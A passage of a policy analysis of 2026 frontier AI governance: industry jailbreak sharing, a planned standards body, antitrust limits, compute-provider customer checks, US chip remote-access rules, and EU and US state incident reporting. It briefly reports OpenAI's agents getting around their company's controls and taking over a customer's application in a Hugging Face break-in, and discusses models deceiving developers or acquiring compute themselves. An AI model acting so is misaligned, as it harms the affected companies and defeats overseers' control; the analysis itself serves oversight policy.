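The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also restricts members to nine permitted uses of the information, all limited to safety and security. If Google reports a jailbreak, Amazon may test its own models against it, train them to resist it or improve the systems that detect misuse. Those systems could presumably include the monitoring on Bedrock, so a warning from one developer could help protect another developer's model on Amazon's cloud.

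The nine uses do not include passing the information to a government or an affected customer. The full agreement may allow this, but the companies have not published the text. A LessWrong commenter made the same complaint in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, noting that outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces the agreement.

The published examples give little detail. Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reported that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve a legitimate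 scientist or an attacker. The update said this work had led to concrete improvements, but it gave no example of one company's warning leading to a repair at another.

The most specific account of this sharing concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, against the stronger model's terms of service. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that this transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting such copying by Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post that cites Bloomberg. The safety argument is real, but these companies also lose money when others copy their models, which may explain why they cooperated so readily despite being rivals.

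### Who is outside the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Meserole still counted six members in June 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the three main cloud platforms for Claude, are all members. Amazon and Google also design chips, but Nvidia, the main chip maker, is not a member. Neither are Oracle and SpaceX, which rent computing power to developers.

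A company that only rents out computers might not qualify for membership in the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, that they have a safety review that can delay a release, and that they support outside research. Applicants must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. These conditions keep out companies with nothing to contribute, but also some that could use a warning, such as a data center operator whose machines hold another company's model weights.

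In the 2026 incidents, the companies that most needed information were often not members of the Forum. These included Hugging Face, JFrog and Modal, so the agreement gave OpenAI no channel for warning them. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, but it intended to start with other frontier AI companies.

The Forum separates this kind of exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event. It argues that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a duty to report. That is probably true of early warnings and near misses. But a company could also use the distinction to discuss an embarrassing failure with competitors without telling regulators, so the Forum's approach works well only if separate laws require companies to report serious incidents.

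### The standards body planned for 2027

Information sharing leaves each company free to ignore what it learns. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed going further by creating a US organization, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A few days earlier, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had said that the company would build voluntary standards "with or without government support" and that it also wanted mandatory laws.

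Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally hoped for federal oversight. A draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, and the White House told the three developers to agree among themselves first. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The original article, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, gave a launch target of the end of 2026 or early 2027.

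The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and certify auditors. It would also decide which models count as frontier models. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. Some members thought that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, lacked the resources to run enough tests, while others were unsure how to divide the work.

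The three companies had apparently not launched the body by early December, so it will probably start certifying auditors too late for the first deadline under the White House Accord. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by that deadline, December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Google would give the body one large compute provider from the start. The rest of the membership was undecided in September, and the published accounts do not name Amazon, Microsoft or Nvidia as members. Nvidia seems unlikely to volunteer because Huang opposed the earlier plan. The first round of assessments was not expected to cover Meta or the developers of open models, though later rounds might if their models became capable enough.

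The body's powers are even less clear. The companies are modeling it on FINRA, the organization that regulates US brokerage firms, but Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they have not set out how they would enforce the standards. FINRA can fine a broker or bar one from the business because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A voluntary body has neither compulsory membership nor government supervision. It could refuse to certify a model, publish its findings or expel a member, but an expelled company could keep training and selling its models.

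Compute providers could make the penalty much more serious by refusing to rent chips to a developer that failed the tests, but this would be among the most legally risky agreements the members could make.

### Why competitors risk liability when they agree on safety

US antitrust law can forbid companies from agreeing to do something that each could lawfully do alone. Anthropic was free to set its 30-day retention rule for Fable because customers who disliked it could use another developer's model. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed on the same rule, attackers would have had fewer other models to use, but so would a bank with good reasons to object to the rule.

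The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit production. They judge most others, including many technical standards, by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. A customer who wins a lawsuit under the Act can collect three times their loss.

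Good intentions do not exempt competitors from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

The table applies these principles to agreements that AI companies might make. The risk ratings are rough, and much would depend on the details.

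| What the companies agree to do | Main concern | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about a jailbreak | Talks could drift into prices or product plans | Low |
| Use a common safety test | The test could favor the companies that wrote it | Moderate |
| Impose the same data retention rule | Customers lose a choice | Moderate to high |
| Delay their next models together | Customers get less, or get it later | High |
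| Refuse chips to a developer that fails a test | Competitors jointly shut out a rival | High |

Given this, the Forum's limits on what members share and what they may do with it make sense. The limits keep its work near the top of the table.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over the kind of conduct in the fourth row. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Six days before the suit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and the heads of the other companies had backed it.

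The subscribers have a difficult case, because a court will usually want facts that point to an actual agreement, and similar public statements don't necessarily show one. The subscribers might cite OpenAI's statement that it had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks, but those talks concerned safety standards and did not include SpaceXAI. Even a weak suit can make a company's lawyers more cautious about meeting with competitors.

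### Whether the companies need an exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. By mid-September, the senators' text was part of the annual defense bill, but Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In early December, Congress was still weighing what to include in the bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

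The companies disagree about whether they need this protection. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the three developers could coordinate on safety without one, and pointed to airlines, which have long helped each other prevent accidents. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what was allowed. Meserole had also listed clear guidance on antitrust and export controls among the priorities in the testimony to Congress.

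Lehane is probably right about exchanging warnings. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Forum's members have used their channel for more than a year. But in December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so lawyers have less to rely on when companies want to share newer kinds of safety information.

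Amodei had more reason to worry about a joint slowdown. But the Banks–Schiff bill, as Claims Journal describes it, covers sharing information, so it would mostly protect work that is already fairly safe legally. It would not clearly cover an agreement to delay a model, impose common terms on customers or cut off a developer's chip supply.

### The danger to smaller companies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. According to 李, some people in the industry similarly worried that developers of open models might find it hard to take part in setting the rules at the planned standards body.

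Companies have used safety standards to keep out competitors before. In 1980, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires learned that an American fire-safety association might approve plastic tubing in its widely used electrical code. They recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it narrowly failed. A maker of plastic tubing sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. The steel companies had followed the association's formal rules, and some may have sincerely believed that plastic was a fire hazard.

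An AI standard could do the same thing less openly. Google can easily pay several outside firms for months of testing, while a company with 50 employees may not survive the delay. The developer of an open model can't promise to monitor every user, because it does not run the model for them. Lehane says strict requirements should apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems. That would protect small developers, as long as employees of those few companies are not the only people deciding which models count as "frontier".

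A 2004 US law gives standards organizations an incentive to admit outsiders. An organization that registers and uses open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal can limit its antitrust damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The companies that take part do not get this protection. For the AI body, such procedures would probably mean giving Cohere, Meta and customers a real say in its standards. Those standards would then be easier to defend in court and harder to dismiss as a cartel's, but they might also be weaker, since some of the new participants would vote against strict rules.

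## Government rules that make compute providers check their customers

Companies that jointly refuse to supply chips to a developer risk an antitrust suit, but a government can require them by law to refuse. It can also make compute providers check who is renting their chips and for what purpose, much as it makes banks check who is moving money.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US require know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. They started from a gap in US export controls, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but still allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips over the internet.

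They opposed a complete ban on such rentals because it would drive customers away from American cloud companies and push China to build its own capacity. They preferred supervised rental because a provider can see how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

A year later, Heim and colleagues extended the idea from identifying customers to checking what they do.

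### Four jobs for a compute provider

If a little-known company asked to rent 20,000 chips for five months, the provider under the 2024 scheme would secure the building and network to prevent theft of the resulting model. It would record what the company rented and when, so that investigators could use the records after an incident. It would also verify the company's identity and check that its activity matched what it had declared. If the company broke the rules, the provider would enforce them by slowing or stopping its work or closing its account.

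Governments already make some private companies check their customers. Airlines, for example, check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. Compute providers suit this role because there are few of them, each serves many developers, and they have their own information about their customers. Without them, a regulator mostly depends on what developers report about themselves.

Some of the four jobs are easier than others. Providers already keep most of the records for billing, and they can close an account whenever they like. Heim and colleagues thought that good providers could protect a careful customer against most opportunistic attackers, but "almost certainly" not against state-backed hackers. A provider can't stop a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, because it doesn't otherwise know which model is running.

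For a customer this large, the identity check should go well beyond a credit card. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own a high-risk client, and a compute provider could do the same. Egan and Heim added that such checks could stop an AI system from acquiring computing power for itself. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, however, OpenAI's agents took over an application that belonged to an existing customer of the cloud company Modal, so a check at sign-up would have found nothing wrong.

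### What a provider can learn without reading customers' data

The table summarizes the kinds of information that Heim and colleagues examined:

| Information | Examples | What it can show | How a customer might hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, internet address | Who is renting | Give false details |
| Bills | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Very difficult |
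| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Change how the work runs, probably making it slower |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | The same, more precisely | The same |
| Code and data | Training data, model settings | What the model is learning | No need, since providers normally don't look |

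Training a large model produces a recognizable pattern of chip use and network traffic. In 2024, a frontier training run would probably have kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little to or from the internet. A service that answers users' questions sends and receives data all the time, and gets busier when its users are awake. In six interviews, providers said they often already measured chip use and traffic to improve their services.

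Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. Researchers trained classifiers on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs at MIT and reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI work across ten model designs. Other classifiers used only power consumption. But researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' work varies more. Even a 5% error rate may be too high, because a provider that classified 200 large jobs a year would get about ten wrong, and a false alarm could lead to an investigation of an innocent customer.

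Heim and colleagues therefore suggested asking customers to declare what they intend to do. An automated classifier would compare the declaration with the measurements, and staff would follow up on unclear cases.

Classification has probably become harder since then because developers now do more reinforcement learning. For much of that training, the model is producing answers, so the chips do the same work as when they serve users.

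A provider can't tell from measurements of power or traffic whether the developer tested its model for dangerous abilities. With more development, confidential computing, which isolates data inside the hardware, might let a customer prove facts like this to the provider without showing its code.

### What 10^26 operations looks like to a provider

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A compute provider can estimate from its billing records whether a customer could have run that many operations.

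Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume this one reaches 40% of its top speed:

- 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds is about 3.5 × 10^19 operations per chip per day.
- 10^26 divided by that number is about 2.9 million chip-days.
- With 20,000 chips, the run takes about 145 days.

A provider that has only the bills doesn't know the 40% figure, so it has to assume full speed, which gives 2.5 × 10^26 operations for the same rental. This overestimate is still useful, because if even this maximum is below the threshold, the provider can ignore the customer.

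A developer can hide the run by splitting it. Training software regularly saves the state of the model, and the developer can copy that to another data center and continue there. If it uses five providers in turn, with 20,000 chips at each for 29 days, each provider handles about 2 × 10^25 operations. Even if each provider assumed the chips ran at full speed, it would calculate 5 × 10^25, half the threshold, so none would have to report anything. Money launderers similarly break one large payment into several small ones, which banks call structuring.

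Using all five providers at once is harder because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and in 2024 large training runs still needed them to be close together.

Somebody has to add up the five providers' records to detect the split run. Heim and colleagues proposed standard reports that a regulator could combine. The regulator would also need to know that all five customers were the same developer, so the identity check has to identify the real owners behind a front company. Providers could risk violating antitrust law if they compared records directly, so Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what they may share.

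### The proposal of January 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. Providers would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers, a requirement much like a flow-down clause but imposed by law.

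The proposal did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted it to include those using frontier amounts of computing power, because a domestic company could also develop a dangerous model.

The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Donald Trump issued the first, on identifying foreign customers, in January 2021, in the last days of his first term. Biden's 2023 order added the reports on AI training, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. He left the 2021 order in place then, but Commerce appears never to have completed the rule.

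### The rule of November 2026

Commerce later took a different approach and regulated rented computing through its controls on chips. The department had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Under that earlier position, a data center in Malaysia could rent a Chinese company chips that nobody was allowed to ship to China.

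Commerce had also long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export if they couldn't download it. This helps explain the legal doubts about the June order on Fable 5, whose users sent it requests rather than downloading it.

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Commerce's export control office issued it, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

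The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them abroad, when the company involved knows that they will go to a data center supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. The bureau decides on license applications case by case.

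Three kinds of companies have to investigate the ownership of their customers:

| Company | What it has to find out | When it needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter | Whether the data center will supply Chinese companies above the threshold | Before it ships the chips |
| Data center operator | Who owns or controls its customers, and how much computing power they get | Before it exceeds the threshold, or by February 17, 2027 if it was already supplying them |
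| Foreign chip factory | Who owns or controls the company that designed the chip | Before it exports an advanced chip to a restricted destination, unless it can show that the chip is not a controlled type |

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. If the chip in the earlier example uses 16-bit numbers, it scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips.

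Those 750 chips can be in one data center or spread across several that are networked to work as a unit. Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 of these chips and rents them to local banks. If it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer a year later, it needs a license to do so, even if it bought the chips secondhand and has no contract with the American seller.

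Malaysia is also one of five countries, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any of them. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports, but they still need a license to supply Chinese customers above the threshold.

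The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. An operator can therefore rent 2,000 chips to a Chinese retailer for recommendations without a license, but the retailer could use them to train a language model. The operator now has a legal reason to know how the retailer is using the chips. It could ask the retailer to declare the use and check the declaration against power and network measurements, as Heim and colleagues suggested.

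### Penalties

The rule still applies to an operator that avoids asking questions. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness from an operator's deliberate failure to look.

A company that breaks the rule faces the general penalties for export violations. Willful violations carry fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is greater. The civil fine on a $500 million order of chips could be $1 billion.

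Losing access to chips could hurt a data center more than a fine would. Operators that already serve large Chinese customers and do not get a license in time may "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. A government that wants its data center industry to grow therefore has a reason to police that industry.

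The bureau also suggests that some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers may have been illegal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". They may still lead operators to drop Chinese customers instead of applying for a license.

### First effects

By early December, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, and operators with existing Chinese customers still had until February to get a license. Most of the reported effects were therefore forecasts. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

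The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new models at Z.AI and DeepSeek, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, were already behind schedule. It attributed the delays to the rule and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger defenses against distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also described pressure from both. The report about Z.AI came only a week after the rule took effect, so distillation defenses or worries about the coming rule may explain more of the delay than the rule itself.

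The two measures also depend on each other. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) pointed out that distillation could weaken the chip controls because it lets Chinese developers build on their American rivals' abilities. A Chinese developer with fewer chips has more reason to copy, so the government's rule will work better if American developers can stop it.

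China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on November 17, two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers may object to their compute provider reporting on them. Heim and colleagues replied that their scheme covers a few companies with enormous bills, and that providers already collect most of the information. They also noted that European privacy law protects individuals' data more strictly than companies' data.

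AI companies worry that reporting rules could expose trade secrets. The size and starting date of a training run can help a competitor guess when the next model will arrive. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all rent out chips and develop their own models, so a company's provider is often also its competitor. But the provider already has the billing data, so a reporting rule mainly gives the government access too. Under the proposed solution, providers would keep the detailed records unless there is a violation or a legal demand, and regulators would get combined figures for ordinary purposes.

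That should satisfy most American customers. Foreign customers may still not want the US government to have a record of their computing. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, particularly to other governments.

### Computing abroad and computing in-house

If the US is the only country whose providers check their customers, a developer can avoid the checks by renting from a foreign provider. In 2023, Egan and Heim thought the US could still achieve a lot alone because most cloud providers were based there and the country had great influence over the supply of chips. They considered international cooperation essential in the longer term.

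The November rule applies to data centers in any country, but only if they use chips under US control. It doesn't cover a data center in China that runs on Chinese-made chips, and it gives Chinese developers a reason to buy more of those chips.

The rule applies when chips leave the United States or change use abroad, so it also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips located in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to identify that company.

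A developer that owns its data centers is harder to check than one that rents. Google, Meta and SpaceX can train models on their own chips, so no outside provider has billing records of the work. Heim and colleagues argued that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. But if SpaceX has to keep the records on its own Grok models, the regulator is again relying on the developer's word, which the scheme was meant to avoid. The regulator would need inspectors or other evidence, such as records of chip purchases and electricity use. Until it has them, developers that rent, such as Anthropic, will face stricter checks than those that can afford to build their own data centers.

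### Why 10^26 may be the wrong number

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms and said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

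Under Biden's threshold, a compute provider would therefore have had no reason to report most of the Claude models released in 2026. The estimates are also a problem, because outsiders often use them to judge which models a threshold would cover.

One response is to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim had expected training to become more efficient and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. At 10^25 operations, the earlier example needs only about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,000 chips for 145 days. Many more companies can afford that, including plenty with harmless projects, so providers would have to check more customers and would raise more false alarms.

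Counting all the compute a customer uses would probably work better than counting one training run at a time. Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could calculate this total without knowing what the jobs were. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic buys so much that it would exceed any plausible limit on total use, however efficiently it trained each model. A regulator could use the total to decide which companies to watch, but someone would still have to test those companies' models to find out which are dangerous.

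The November rule avoids part of the problem because it limits how much capacity a Chinese company can use at once. At the speed in the example, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. Moving the job from one provider to the next would not speed it up, since each provider has to stay under the same limit. A Chinese developer would have to rent from at least 27 separate data centers to assemble 20,000 chips without a license. If it connected the data centers to train a single model, the bureau could argue that they were linked and count them together.

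Developers can still train smaller models within the limit. In 145 days, 750 chips can perform about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and developers can do more with that much computation as algorithms improve.

### Rules on access and rules on conduct

These rules control who gets computing power, but they don't require customers to use it safely. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to keep advanced AI from supporting the weapons, spying and cyberattacks of countries it considers a threat, so it mainly looks at where a customer comes from. Under the November rule, a Chinese company with a license could train a model without testing it for dangerous abilities, unless the bureau made testing a condition of the license. An American developer with a million chips has no safety duties under the rule.

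The 2024 proposal would have required compute providers to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it would not have set any standard for the models. Biden's order required American developers to report the results of their safety tests, but it did not require models to pass them.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came a little closer. It would have controlled exports of some model weights and given certain foreign data centers easier access to chips if they met security standards. But those standards mainly addressed theft and smuggling, so a data center could have met all of them while its customer trained a model with no safeguards. The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally repeals most of it.

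Heim and colleagues described a way to make access to compute depend on how developers behave. A provider could refuse to train or run a model until the developer showed that it had the necessary license or certificate. The provider would only check the document, so another law would first have to require the license and define what a safe model is. The US has no such federal law.

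## Legal duties that reach partners: the EU, the US states and the White House Accord

The European Union, California and New York regulate developers of advanced AI models, but none of them requires a license before release. Their laws put nearly all the duties on the developer and few on a company that hosts another developer's model. The main European rules for suppliers will not apply until December 2027.

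### What a developer owes the companies that build on its model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats models and AI systems separately. A system is a product, such as the network engineers' assistant, and may contain another company's model. The act calls the model's developer the "provider" and the software company a "downstream provider".

Since August 2, 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give downstream providers enough information to understand what a model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the act. The minimum includes:

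- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of systems it can go into
- the usage policy and the license
- the technical requirements for building it into a product
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it

Developers can protect trade secrets. They also keep a fuller file that only regulators can request, which covers matters such as the computing power used in training. The minimum list for downstream providers omits past incidents and how often the safety classifiers fail, which the software company might most want to know.

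In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. Signatories promise to answer a downstream provider's request for further information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. OpenAI signed that summer, as CIO Dive noted, and so did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the act.

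Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository remains its provider, so a cloud platform does not become the provider by hosting it. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few cloud customers who fine-tune a model will come close to that threshold.

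### Written agreements with suppliers

The AI Act is stricter about "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess people's credit or act as safety components in a power grid. A company that sells such a system must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the seller needs to comply with the act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

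Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool that uses Claude on Bedrock. The company has to keep logs and show that the tool is accurate, so it needs information about the model from Anthropic and probably help with records from AWS. The act's wording seems broad enough to cover AWS, which supplies a service. But the act leaves the terms to the companies, and a small software firm can't dictate them to Amazon. The Commission may recommend standard terms, but companies would not have to use them.

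This duty was set to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. CIO Dive's August 2027 date for the act's full effect comes from the old schedule.

Even then, the penalty for ignoring the duty may be small. The act lists the breaches of the high-risk rules that can bring a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the original list leaves out the duty to have a written agreement. Any fine for breaching that duty would depend on the law of each member country.

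### Model weights on someone else's computers

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The act makes no exception for rented infrastructure, so if Claude's weights are in an AWS data center, Anthropic is responsible to the European Commission for their security. Anthropic dropped the third-party environments criterion from its own policy, but European law still gives it a similar responsibility.

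Under the Code of Practice, developers keep a register of every device and location where they store the weights. They also limit physical access to data centers, have the sites inspected for unauthorized people and devices, and run background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights. Developers can use other measures that achieve the same aims.

Anthropic can't put these protections in place in Amazon's buildings unless Amazon agrees, so it has to secure them by contract. The code has no separate security standard for cloud hosts. It also leaves open a question from the LessWrong dispute, because an AWS technician is not Anthropic's employee and may not count as its contractor either.

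The code encourages partners to report problems. Developers who sign it tell downstream companies and users how to report serious incidents to them. They may also offer other companies tools for reducing the model's risks. But the partners have made no commitments under the code, so a platform that finds a problem can choose not to use the reporting channel.

### European deadlines and fines

The AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The code turns this into fixed deadlines:

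| What the model helped cause | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

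The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

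A withdrawal order would affect cloud platforms even if the Commission addressed it only to the developer, as the US order on Fable 5 did in June.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A covered company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

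New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to match California's law more closely:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
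| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty applies to frontier developers of any size, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, and only from large developers.

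Both states require reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk becomes real
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

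A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

These definitions leave out many harmful incidents. If a criminal uses a model to write ransomware and one hospital patient dies, the developer probably has nothing to report to either state, because it did not lose control of the model and the harm is far below the catastrophic level. The July break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke deception.

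The bill New York's legislature first passed would have covered some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone, including the theft of model weights, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced this with California's narrower list.

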